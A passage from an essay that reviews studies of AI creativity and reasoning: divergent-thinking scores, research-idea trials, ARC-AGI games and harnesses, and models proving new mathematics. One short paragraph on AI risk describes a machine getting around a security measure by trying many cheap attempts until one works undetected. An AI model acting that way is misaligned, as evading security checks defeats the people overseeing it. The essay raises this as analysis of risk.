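The largest comparisons use a quicker test, the Divergent Association Task, which asks for ten words as different from one another as possible. "Rosemary" and "prickle" are further apart than "shoes" and "soccer". A computer scores the answers, using a program that has gone through a huge amount of web text and given each word a list of numbers, v, based on the words that occur near it. Words that keep similar company get similar lists. For ten words the score is

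100 × (1 − the average of vᵢ·vⱼ / (‖vᵢ‖ ‖vⱼ‖) over all 45 pairs).

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between two lists. It is 1 when the lists point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. An average cosine of 0.2 gives a score of 80.

*Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026) compared 100,000 people with models released between January 2023 and June 2025, taking 500 answers from each model. Several models beat the average person. None beat the average of the more creative half, and the top tenth of people were further ahead still. Newer models were not always better, and GPT-4-turbo did clearly worse than GPT-4. Raising GPT-4's "temperature", a setting that makes the model pick less probable tokens more often, raised its score. At the highest setting tested, its average was above 72% of the human scores.

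In October 2026 Zhuo, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity*, published a comparison of 35 models with 26,585 people from 159 countries. The people averaged 80.86. The models ranged from 14 million weights to 2.4 trillion, and each answered 700 times. Larger models scored higher, but the gains shrank with size. The curve that fitted the scores best was

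score = 66.80 + 11.37 s − 2.87 s² + a constant for the model's family,

where s is the logarithm (base 10) of the model's size, apparently in billions of weights. On that reading the curve peaks near 100 billion weights and then turns down. A quadratic curve has to turn somewhere, however, and the researchers had to rely on estimates for the sizes of the OpenAI and Anthropic models. A model's developer mattered at least as much as its size. For a given size, Mistral's models scored about 7 points above OpenAI's and Qwen's about 5 below, a gap of nearly two standard deviations of the human scores.

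If this pattern holds, making models bigger will not by itself make them much more original in this sense. Zhuo and colleagues suggest that the supply of human text may be running out and that training on human preferences may also affect the results. They could not test some of the largest models of 2026, such as Anthropic's Mythos.

### What the scores measure

All of these tests measure divergent thinking, the ability to produce many varied ideas in response to an open question. *Evaluating the predictive validity of four divergent thinking tasks* notes that many such tests are used to predict creative potential rather than to measure creative work directly. The prediction rests on studies of people, which found that those who score well also tend to achieve more in creative fields. That link may not hold for a machine that handles language very differently, and Brooks's warning about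 inferring competence from performance applies here too. MIT Technology Review's *AI just beat a human test for creativity* (2023) similarly noted that the results may show only that AI can pass creativity tests.

The scores do reflect some ability to tell which meanings are far apart. When Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues asked for any ten words, without asking for different ones, every model scored lower, so the models had been following the instruction. But the test rewards only distance between meanings. A program that drew rare words at random could also do well, and the words don't have to serve any purpose.

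Creative work also requires choosing among ideas and developing the good ones. Byrge, Guzik and Gilde found in *Artificial Intelligence and the creative process* that researchers had studied this side of AI much less, and *GenAI Creativity in Narrative Tasks* (2024) found that ChatGPT could not meaningfully evaluate or refine its own output. Longer pieces of writing test this better than lists do. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues had the models write haikus and film synopses, and used a computer to measure how widely the words in each text ranged. The human texts ranged more widely than those by GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues also cite a study that used a version of the Torrance test for creative writing, in which stories by language models passed three to ten times less often than stories by professional writers.

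### Sameness and copying

Average scores don't show how often a model repeats itself. GPT-4-turbo put the word "ocean" in more than 90% of its lists of ten unrelated words. GPT-4 used "microscope" in 70% of its lists and "elephant" in 60%. People's most common word, "car", appeared in 1.4% of their lists. A single list from GPT-4 may be more varied than a typical person's, but 500 lists from GPT-4 are, taken together, far less varied than lists from 500 people. In 2023, Koivisto and Grassini kept to 11 sessions per chatbot because the answers had begun to recur.

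This comparison is a little unfair to the model because it has no memory of earlier sessions. Asking it 500 times is like asking one person 500 times and wiping their memory in between. But millions of people use the same few models, so the repetition matters in practice, even if it is weak evidence of what a model could do in one long session. Higher temperatures reduced the repetition. Franceschelli and Musolesi partly blame training with human preferences, which keeps a model close to answers people have approved and makes its text less diverse.

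There is less evidence that different models all resemble one another. "Elephant" was also GPT-3.5's most frequent word, but OpenAI made both models. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues statistically mapped the texts by similarity and found that the human haikus and synopses were clearly separate from the machines', and that each model's texts had their own region. This suggests that the models have recognisable styles that differ from one another and from human writing.

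Koivisto and Grassini acknowledged that the chatbots may have scored well by retrieving ideas from their training text, which outsiders cannot inspect. Psychologists have used the Alternate Uses Task for decades, and many answers to it are online. People may also remember uses they have heard of, but the objection applies less to them because they have read far less. Koivisto and Grassini recommended entirely new tests for which no prior ideas exist.

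One task in the newest study, by Zhuo and colleagues, has the same weakness. The researchers asked each model to summarize the plots of 250 films, given only the title and year, and scored the variety of the language. The films were real, so a model could have relied on summaries from its training data. The researchers suggest using invented titles next time.

Longer texts are less likely to be copied word for word. Franceschelli and Musolesi accept that models often produce text that is not in their training data, because the software picks tokens partly at random and users give such varied prompts, but they doubt that this text differs much from its sources. For a two-word idea about a box, nobody can tell whether it was copied without searching the training text, and even a thorough search could miss the same idea in different words.

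### Research ideas before and after the experiment

Research proposals avoid some of these problems, because experts can judge whether an idea is new to their field and then test whether it works. In 2024 Si and colleagues had a language model and human researchers propose ideas on the same topics. Other researchers rated the proposals without knowing which were which, and judged the model's ideas more novel than the humans'. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the model worked inside a larger program that looked up relevant papers, had the model write 4,000 rough ideas per topic, and removed duplicates. The program then ranked the remaining ideas in a Swiss tournament, which repeatedly pairs ideas with similar records of wins.

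This was better evidence of originality than a list of uses for a rope, because the judges knew the field and the people who ran the program supplied only a topic. But a proposal can seem novel because nobody has tried it, and the reason may be that it won't work. According to *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, people in the early studies found models' ideas highly novel, but often less feasible or less well grounded than human ones.

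For the follow-up, *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), 43 expert researchers each carried out an idea assigned to them at random, from either a person or the model. Reviewers then rated the results. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* gives the changes in the average ratings:

| Rating | Change for the model's ideas | Change for people's ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
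| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

Before anyone had run the experiments, reviewers expected the model's ideas to be more effective than the human ones, rating them 6.00 to 4.83. Afterwards, the human ideas scored higher, 4.78 to 4.13, and the order reversed in the same way on many of the ratings. The human lead in effectiveness was not statistically significant when the researchers compared idea by idea, so the study does not firmly establish that people's ideas were better. But scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four ratings.

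The researchers who carried out the ideas had made some changes, such as substituting one evaluation method for another, but these did not explain the drop in scores. When reviewers read a proposal, they had to guess whether it would work. When they read the finished study, they had the experimental results and could hold the idea to a stricter standard. Scores for people's ideas barely changed, so the original raters had overestimated the model's ideas in particular. One possible reason is that a model trained on text and human approval learns what a promising proposal looks like, while a researcher who proposes an experiment has usually watched similar ones fail.

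The follow-up weakens the case that language models are good at research, but it doesn't show that they can't originate anything. An idea that fails may still be new, and most human ideas fail too. The model also couldn't test its proposals and revise them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* lists this as an open problem and calls for systems that use experimental results to revise their ideas. Agents that can run code can do this in some fields, so the ratings of ideas from 2024 are a poor guide to what they can discover.

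Feedback also matters for AI risk. A machine that lacked good judgement could still get around a security measure if it could try many ideas quickly and cheaply and see which worked. It would have trouble if each attempt was slow or expensive, or if a failure would alert people.

### Which kind of originality the tests reach

Boden counted an unfamiliar combination of familiar ideas as creative. A cat amusement park in a cardboard box is a modest example. The research proposals, which experts rated as novel without knowing their source, are better ones. If "machines cannot originate ideas" means that they can produce only what someone has already put into them, these results are strong evidence against it. Copying may explain some of the short answers, but it can't easily explain every story and proposal that models have written on request.

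Franceschelli and Musolesi argue that when a language model writes a poem about a mathematical theory, the surprising part is the idea of putting mathematics into verse, which came from the user. They think language models can manage combinational or exploratory creativity at most, and that the training methods of the time could not produce transformational creativity, which changes the rules of a field. They argue that training a system to follow the existing distribution of text does not push it to depart from that distribution. This argument applies to models trained on prediction and human approval, but less clearly to reasoning models, whose training also rewards right answers.

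None of the tests in this period measured transformational creativity. An Alternate Uses Task fixes the object and the question, and the research study fixed the topic and required a proposal that reviewers could judge by their field's standards. An idea that changed those standards might have scored badly. So the tests did not refute Deutsch's claim that trained programs cannot create new explanations, or the narrower version of Lovelace's objection, that machines can recombine ideas but never make a conceptual leap.

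Other critics object that a machine's ideas are never really its own. Franceschelli and Musolesi (2021), in *Creativity and Machine Learning*, report that Boden distinguished whether computers could do things that at least appear creative from whether they could ever really be creative. She thought science could investigate the first question, but the second was partly a philosophical worry about meaning and partly "a disguised request for a moral political decision". Better scores on creativity tests will not answer the second question.

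## 2023 to 2026: reasoning models on explanations and unfamiliar problems

Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull (2023) shared Deutsch's view that explanation is the mark of a real mind, and they too drew on Popper. In *The False Promise of ChatGPT*, an essay for The New York Times, they argued that programs like ChatGPT can describe and predict but cannot explain. If you let go of an apple, "The apple falls" describes what happened, and "The apple will fall if I open my hand" predicts it. An explanation gives the reason, and so also covers what would have happened otherwise. Without gravity, the apple would not have fallen. They concluded that the predictions of machine learning systems "will always be superficial and dubious".

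### A stubborn man and impossible languages

Chomsky and colleagues gave the example of "John is too stubborn to talk to", which means that nobody can reason with John. They thought a program might well take it to mean that John refuses to talk to people. A program that had learned that "John ate" means John ate something or other might likewise read "talk to" as "talk to someone or other".

The critics did not report trying the sentence on ChatGPT. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson tried it within days and wrote on his blog that ChatGPT interpreted it correctly from context. One user's trial is weak evidence about a model's grammar, but the critics had chosen the example themselves.

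They also claimed that such programs learn humanly possible and impossible languages with equal ease. To test this, Julie Kallini and colleagues trained small GPT-2 models from scratch in *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024), some on ordinary English and others on English altered by rules no human language follows. Some altered versions shuffled the words of each sentence, and another put a marker for the verb's ending exactly four words after the verb. The models learned the altered versions less efficiently than English, though the gap was small for the four-word rule. The claim of equal ease was therefore wrong for these models, but this result doesn't show that they learn English as children do.

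It is harder to test whether a model can explain why an apple falls, because many textbooks give the explanation and a model that gets it right may be repeating them. A proper test needs a rule that was not in the model's training data.

### Arkoudas's 21 problems

Konstantine Arkoudas, a computer scientist who had worked with Bringsjord on formal logic, made a broader claim in *GPT-4 Can't Reason* (2023). He gave GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, 21 problems in arithmetic, logic, scheduling, spatial reasoning and common sense. In one, Mable's heart rate was 75 at 9 a.m., her blood pressure was 120 over 80 at 7 p.m., and she died at 11 p.m. Asked whether she was alive at noon, GPT-4 answered that it was impossible to say for certain.

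In another, five blocks stand in a stack. The second from the top is green and the fourth is not. Is there a green block directly on top of one that isn't green? There must be, because if the third block is green, it sits on the fourth, and if it isn't, the second sits on it. GPT-4 got this wrong too. Arkoudas saw flashes of brilliance in its answers but concluded that it was "utterly incapable of reasoning".

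Readers who retried Arkoudas's problems on GPT-4 reported correct answers to some of them. GPT-4's answers can vary between attempts because it picks tokens partly at random. The correct answers suggest that it could solve such problems, but not reliably. Arkoudas also chose the problems by hand, so GPT-4's failures on them can't be used to estimate its error rate.

A computer can check the answer to the block puzzle, and developers now train reasoning models on problems of this kind. According to ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems. A model could hardly get that score without chaining many valid steps, so Arkoudas's general conclusion is false of the best current models. They might still get one of his 21 problems wrong. A right answer would now be weak evidence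 of reasoning, because the problems and his solutions have been online since 2023.

### Puzzles with a new rule each time

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, had designed puzzles in 2019 to get around this difficulty. In the series, now called ARC-AGI, every puzzle has its own rule, so a stored answer to one doesn't solve another. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) explains that a solver typically sees two to six pairs of small coloured grids. In each pair, an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second, perhaps by letting objects fall or by removing everything except the largest shape. The solver must then apply the rule to a new grid. The puzzles assume only very basic knowledge, such as what an object is. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, withholds some puzzles for scoring.

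LLMs without reasoning training did badly on the original puzzles. GPT-4o scored about 5%, while a preview of o3, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, scored 75.7% in December 2024. The foundation then released a harder set, ARC-AGI-2, on which the best score in its May 2025 paper was 3.0%. By December 2025, ARC Prize (2025) had verified scores of 37.6% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 54% for a program that the company Poetiq had built around Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The Decoder reports that, with a later model, Poetiq's program had the model write code to solve a puzzle, then ran the code, checked the result and corrected errors. In July 2026 Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4% without such help, and in September OpenAI reported 95.0% for Astra in its own launch table.

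Part of this rise may come from practice on similar puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's technical report, concluded that the reasoning of frontier models still depended on how much relevant knowledge they had, and that this had led to new forms of contamination. The foundation's prompts give colours only as numbers, but a Gemini model correctly called 3 "green" in its working. It had presumably seen many such puzzles in training, though not necessarily the ones used for scoring.

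Specialised networks are another reason to be cautious about ARC scores. Cognizant trained a network with 75 million weights from scratch on ARC puzzles alone, in about four hours on a single chip. It solved about 76% of the original public evaluation set, though only about 17% of ARC-AGI-2, and it cannot handle language or anything else outside the grids. A high score therefore shows that a system can infer rules in this format, but not whether it can do so elsewhere.

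### Games without instructions

In March 2026 the foundation replaced the grids with games. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes the design. A player gets no instructions and no stated goal, and has to find out by experiment what the controls do and what counts as winning. People with no preparation solved all 135 games. The score for a level is

min(1, (h / a)²),

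where h is the number of actions that a good first-time human player needed and a is the number that the AI needed. An AI that takes 100 actions where the person took 10 scores 1%, not 10%, so a low score can mean slow success as well as failure.

No frontier model reached 1% at release. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% in the foundation's revised figures. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports the foundation's findings from 160 runs by two slightly later models. In one game, Claude Opus 4.7 had found by its fourth step that one action rotated a bucket and by its sixth that another poured paint, but it never worked out that it had to line up the bucket first to copy the target picture. The models also mistook new games for old ones. GPT-5.5 misidentified parts of a game about combinations of keys as bricks and a paddle, and so took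 the game for Breakout. These failures closely match what Brooks had said of earlier machines, which could identify features correctly without grasping how they fitted together.

Within months, newer models did far better. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, and in July Opus 5 scored 30.2%. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, Opus 5 translated games into algebra and came up with its own equations for reflections. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the software around the model. Astra wrote down the mechanics of a game as logical rules and invented a shorthand to track its state. It used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

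ARC Prize (2026) keeps some of the games hidden so that nobody can memorise them. But Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public, so it may have trained the model on similar games. Results from Witness, Guanghan Ning's private set of puzzle games, give some reason to suspect that it did. Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making its first move, but scored below the older Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning's result concerns Opus 5, not Astra, but it shows that one benchmark can't establish how far an ability extends.

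### Why the harness changes the score

A harness is the software that connects a model to a task. It controls what the model sees at each step, what it keeps from earlier steps and what actions it can take. The foundation's standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves. Its "provider adapter" also preserves the model's reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which condenses a long history so the model can keep using it.

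| Model and date of result | Foundation's own harness | With the provider's settings |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026 (rescored) | 0.50% | not given |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | 30.2% | not given |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, December 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
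| Claude Fable 5.2, December 2026 | 81.2% | not given |

The December figures come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), which is the only source for those on commercial models. Faisal also reports that Yi-Chia Chen's entry scored 91.25% on ARC-AGI-2 in the foundation's contest for systems that run offline. The winner's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026), confirms this result. The previous year's winner scored 24.03%.

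The 38.3% score comes from OpenAI's own test. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, with both settings enabled, solved all six levels of the paint game. No frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first level. The rise from 7.8% to 38.3% is nearly fivefold rather than the threefold rise in the title, so the two percentages probably cover different selections of games.

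The headline of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, gives the harness too much credit. GPT-5.6 Sol had reached only 38.3% five weeks earlier with much the same settings, so the harness cannot account for all of Astra's score.

A harness can supply reasoning that a model can't do itself. In a test with Duke University, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known game with a harness that people had written for it, and 0% on an unfamiliar game. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet rules out any harness that contains knowledge of the benchmark, but accepts general settings that every customer can use. The adapter is acceptable under this rule because it only gives the model its own earlier work. A person who forgot their reasoning after every move and had only a few notes would also play worse, but that wouldn't show that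 they couldn't understand the game. The standard score is still useful for comparing models on equal terms, but the higher score matters more for AI risk because people who deploy agents will give them whatever memory helps.

Deutsch's reassurance depended on the claim that only a mind that creates explanations is good at overcoming unforeseen difficulties. Astra, a trained program, worked out the rules of unfamiliar games and won them. Either this counts as creating explanations, in which case trained programs can create them, or a system can cope with many unforeseen difficulties without creating any. Both possibilities weaken the reassurance, but only partly, because each game is small and self-contained, with a solution that its designers put there. ASCII.jp reports that the foundation calls the test limited and denies that a perfect score proves AGI. The test's next version, planned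 for early 2027, will target what the foundation calls the invention gap, with tasks that require new ideas.

### *The Illusion of Thinking*

Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple had reached a much more negative verdict on reasoning models in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025). They tested models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on four puzzles whose difficulty they could raise step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of n discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 7 for three discs and 1,023 for ten.

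Ordinary LLMs did at least as well as reasoning models on easy versions. Reasoning models did better on versions of medium difficulty, but both kinds of model solved none beyond a certain size. Near that point, the reasoning models also began to write less working, although they had room for more. Putting the method for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt did not help. The researchers took these results as evidence that the models lacked a general reasoning ability that would carry over to larger problems.

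Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written partly as a joke and credited jointly to Claude Opus. The models had to print every move, and he argued that long solutions exceeded their output limit. When asked instead for a program that would print the moves for 15 discs, models wrote one that worked. He also noticed that some versions of another puzzle had no solution. In that puzzle, the player ferries pairs of people across a river under restrictions on who may be left with whom, and a boat for three cannot bring six or more pairs across. The Apple researchers had counted every failure on these versions against the models.

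The impossible versions undermine the river-crossing results, but the output limit explains less of the Tower of Hanoi results. At roughly ten tokens a move, ten discs need about 10,000 tokens, and the models were already failing at that size with up to 64,000 available. Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues reran both puzzles in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). When they used only solvable crossings, the models handled more than 100 pairs. On the Tower of Hanoi, the models still had trouble at about eight discs, even when they could proceed in smaller stages.

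Small slips might account for much of that. If a model gets each move right with probability p, independently of the others, it completes the puzzle with probability

p^(2ⁿ − 1).

At p = 0.999 this is 88% for seven discs, 36% for ten and less than 0.1% for thirteen. So a sudden collapse doesn't necessarily mean that the model no longer understands the method. Later in 2025 Elliot Meyerson and colleagues, in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, split the 20-disc puzzle into single moves. They gave a small OpenAI model the method, had several copies of it vote on each move, and completed all 1,048,575 moves without a mistake. Much of the success was due to how the researchers divided up the task, but the model could evidently apply the method.

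The one finding of the Apple study that holds up is that the reasoning models of early 2025 could not reliably carry out long procedures without tools. It is a poor guide to what the agents of 2026 can do, because they can write a program to solve the puzzle and run it.

### Potemkin understanding

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), by Marina Mancoridis, Keyon Vafa and colleagues, is harder to answer. A few exam questions can test whether a person understands a concept, because people who answer them correctly can usually use the concept elsewhere. The same questions are a valid test of a model only if models misunderstand concepts in the ways people do. When a model passes the exam but then misuses the concept in a way no person would, the researchers call its understanding a "potemkin", after the fake villages in the story about Catherine the Great.

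In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. But when asked to complete a poem in that scheme, it supplied a word that didn't rhyme. When asked whether the word rhymed, it correctly said no.

"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The paper then scored how often models failed to use a concept they had defined correctly, with 0 meaning no errors and 1 meaning no better than guessing. The average score was 0.55 for recognising examples and 0.40 for both producing and editing them.

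These results put numbers on Brooks's warning about inferring competence from performance. They don't show that the models lacked the concepts entirely, because the models did clearly better than guessing, and students can also recite definitions they can't apply. Reasoning training seems to make models contradict themselves far less. When models judged examples they had produced, GPT-4o contradicted itself often (0.64), while the reasoning models o3-mini (0.03) and DeepSeek-R1 (0.04) seldom did. But DeepSeek-R1 still made errors applying the concepts.

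These models are now old, so their percentages do not apply to the models of 2026, but the gap between passing a test and using the knowledge has not closed. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research organisation. None met Epoch AI's standard for employees, not even the two that led its own index of capabilities.

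### Orbits without Newton's law

The closest experimental counterpart to Chomsky's apple is *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), by Vafa and three colleagues. They trained a network of the same general design as an LLM to predict the positions of planets in simulated solar systems, and it did so almost perfectly. But Kepler could also predict orbits, long before Newton explained them with a law that covers falling apples as well:

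F = G m₁m₂ / r².

Here F is the force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant.

To find out whether the network had learned anything like this, the researchers trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet. A network that already represented the right quantities should need few examples, but its predictions were inaccurate. When the researchers searched for a formula to fit them, they got a different, physically meaningless one for each sample of solar systems, including one with a sine nested inside another. They also gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro some of the forces and asked for the rest. Those predictions did not yield Newton's law either, although all three models could have stated it.

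The study is still a counterexample to the idea that a model that predicts accurately must have learned the underlying law, and a better model in 2026 does not change that. But Othello-GPT did learn a usable model of its board through prediction. The two cases may differ in whether some shortcut predicts just as well.

The orbit network also could not experiment. A player of ARC-AGI-3 can try an action and see what happens, and Astra used this to write down rules it had not been given and to plan with them. Those rules covered what would happen if it acted differently, which Chomsky and colleagues had required of an explanation. The result counts against their claim that machine learning systems can only describe and predict, although the mechanics of a small game are far simpler than gravity.

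### Missing understanding and uneven ability

A failure is evidence that a system lacks understanding when the system had everything else it needed and got wrong something that understanding would have supplied. The orbit network's failure on Newton's law meets this condition, and so does Opus 4.7's failure in the paint game, where it had found both controls. Failing an impossible river crossing doesn't meet it, because understanding could not have helped. A slip on the 600th move of a puzzle is an intermediate case, which depends on whether the system can restate the rule, spot the slip and carry on.

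Even a clear failure is evidence only against understanding of the subject in question. Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, wondered how a model that could tackle open mathematical problems could score 7.8% on games that most people find fairly easy. The combination looks strange because people's ability at one tends to go with ability at the other. But the low score isn't evidence that the model misunderstands mathematics, just as Searle's weaker German was no evidence that he misunderstood English. Ethan Mollick, who studies how people use AI, called Claude Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI" for this sort of unevenness, according to thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

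Someone who cites a model's failures as a reason not to fear AI therefore has to show that a dangerous machine would need the ability the model failed to show. Few people would say that a machine must be able to find rhymes or move a thousand discs by hand to be dangerous. It is much more plausible that it would need to work out unfamiliar situations and plan in them, and the best score for that ability on the standard harness rose from 0.50% to 62.7% in under six months.

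## 2025 to 2026: new mathematics and the claim that machines cannot make conceptual leaps

Open problems in mathematics have no known solutions, unlike the games in ARC-AGI-3, whose designers built the solutions in. A model that solves an open problem has therefore produced something its trainers did not have, and mathematicians can check the proof regardless of how the model found it. This makes mathematics a good place to look for originality in machines, although a correct new proof may still rely on existing concepts rather than make a conceptual leap.

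### Programs that propose and checkers that select

Early successes divided the work between a language model and a checker. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes et al., 2023) describes Google DeepMind's FunSearch, which was applied to a problem behind the card game Set, among others. Each card has four features with three possible values, and three cards make a "set" if, for every feature, their values are all the same or all different. At most 20 of the 81 cards can be chosen without including a set. Mathematicians ask the same question about cards with more features, and for eight features nobody knows the answer.

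The researchers wrote a program that adds cards one at a time, but left blank the function that decides which card to try next. FunSearch then repeated these steps, up to about a million times:

1. The language model receives two earlier versions of the function that did well, and writes a new one.
2. Software runs the program with the new function and counts the cards it collects.
3. If the result breaks the rules, the software discards the function. Otherwise it stores the function with its score for later rounds.

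For eight features, FunSearch found a collection of 512 cards, while the largest known before was 496. Its successor AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, edits whole programs. It found a way to multiply two four-by-four grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969 needs. On more than 50 open problems, it matched the best known result in about three quarters of cases and improved on it in about a fifth.

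FunSearch's method looks much like the process of conjecture and criticism that Deutsch took from Popper. Most of the language model's guesses can be worthless, as long as the scoring program reliably picks out the good ones. But Deutsch holds that people also criticise and improve their aims as they go. FunSearch cannot do this, because people choose the problem and write the scoring program, and the search can only look for higher scores.

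The method also needs a score that rewards partial success. A collection of 500 cards is better than one of 496, but half a proof may be worth nothing. Models that write proofs therefore have to do more of the criticism themselves. As it works, a reasoning model tries an approach, looks for flaws, and repairs or drops it. Mathematicians or software then check the finished argument. The software is usually Lean, a programming language in which a computer can confirm that every step of a proof follows. Nobody has to trust the model if Lean has checked the proof, but a person still has to confirm that the statement in Lean is the one mathematicians wanted to prove.

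### Ten solutions that were already in print

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that Weil described as "open for decades". The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing Erdős's problems, called the claim "a dramatic misinterpretation". His site listed a problem as open if he didn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found papers with solutions he had missed.

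The researchers admitted the mistake and deleted most of their posts. The model's search was still useful, because old results are hard to find when different authors use different terms for them. But the episode shows that even people who work for the company that built the model can easily mistake retrieval for discovery. The fact that a problem is listed as open is weak evidence that a solution to it is new.

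By August 2026 OpenAI was publishing Lean proofs with its announcements of new mathematical results. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that ten new results came with Lean proofs, though none had been peer reviewed. A Lean proof guards against errors, but it can't show whether someone had the idea before.

### The unit distance problem

A result from May 2026 is easier to judge, because nine mathematicians worked through it and wrote assessments of it. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart among n points on a plane. Placing the points one unit apart along a line gives n − 1 pairs.

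A square grid does better. The squared distance between two points with whole-number coordinates is a sum of two squares, and some numbers are such sums in several ways. For example, 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², so a point deep inside the grid has 16 neighbours at a distance of √65. If the grid shrinks by a factor of √65, all of those distances become 1. Larger grids allow larger numbers with more such sums, and in this way Erdős got about

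n^(1 + c / log log n)

pairs, where c is a constant. The exponent falls towards 1 as n grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could keep it above 1 by a fixed amount, and most experts believed him.

OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had disproved the conjecture. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, confirmed this and gave a shorter version of the proof. It starts from the fact that one can treat the grid point (a, b) as the complex number a + bi. These numbers form one of many number systems, and in richer systems each number corresponds to a whole list of f complex numbers. The construction then goes as follows:

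1. Choose such a system and find the numbers whose size is exactly 1 in all f places on the list. Suppose that there are at least u^f of them.
2. Collect the numbers whose size is at most R in every place, shifting the system slightly to catch as many as possible.
3. Add a number from step 1 to a number in the collection. Unless the second number is near the edge, the sum is also in the collection, and the two differ by exactly 1 in every place.
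4. Keep only one place from each list. Each number is now a point on the plane, no two points coincide, and the pairs from step 3 are one unit apart.

The number of points is at most (9R²/δ²)^f, and twice the number of pairs is at least (uπR²/4vδ²)^f. Here δ is a minimum spacing between the numbers and v measures how thinly they are spread. Because f is the exponent in both expressions, it cancels when one compares them. The number of pairs grows roughly as the number of points to the power

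log(uπR²/4vδ²) / log(9R²/δ²),

which is greater than 1 whenever u is greater than 36v/π. If someone can find number systems with larger and larger f in which u, v and δ stay the same, they get larger and larger sets of points with the same exponent above 1, and the conjecture is false. A theorem from the 1960s by Golod and Shafarevich supplies suitable systems.

The version that the nine mathematicians wrote out gives only a tiny improvement, with an exponent of about 1 + 6 × 10⁻³⁸. Will Sawin, one of the nine, puts the possible gain much higher, at about one percent more pairs each time the number of points doubles, according to The Decoder. The best proven upper limit has an exponent of 4/3, well above either figure, so nobody knows the true maximum.

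### Where the idea came from

Erdős chose this problem, and people at OpenAI gave it to the model. After that, according to Timothy Gowers, another of the nine, nobody intervened until there was a proof. The model produced the mathematics in one attempt, and people then used OpenAI's coding tool Codex to improve the exposition. *Automation Without Understanding* (2026) adds that this was a general-purpose reasoning model, not one designed for mathematics.

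The crucial idea was to let f grow. Sawin explained that the natural way to generalise Erdős's grid is to pick one richer number system and take more and more of its numbers. Every such system gives the same bound that Erdős had, so people had little reason to expect a sequence of ever richer systems to do better. Jacob Tsimerman thought of letting f grow when he briefly looked for a counterexample himself, but he found it "a very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out.

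Most of the parts were already in the literature. Number theorists had used similar towers of number systems to build error-correcting codes and dense packings of spheres. Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh had used an argument much like the one that supplies the numbers of size 1. Melanie Matchett Wood complained that the model's paper did not properly cite this earlier work. She noted that when a person leaves out such references, readers assume the person had the ideas independently, but the model was "in some sense" familiar with all of the earlier work. But nobody had combined the parts to attack Erdős's problem, so this was not a repeat of October 2025.

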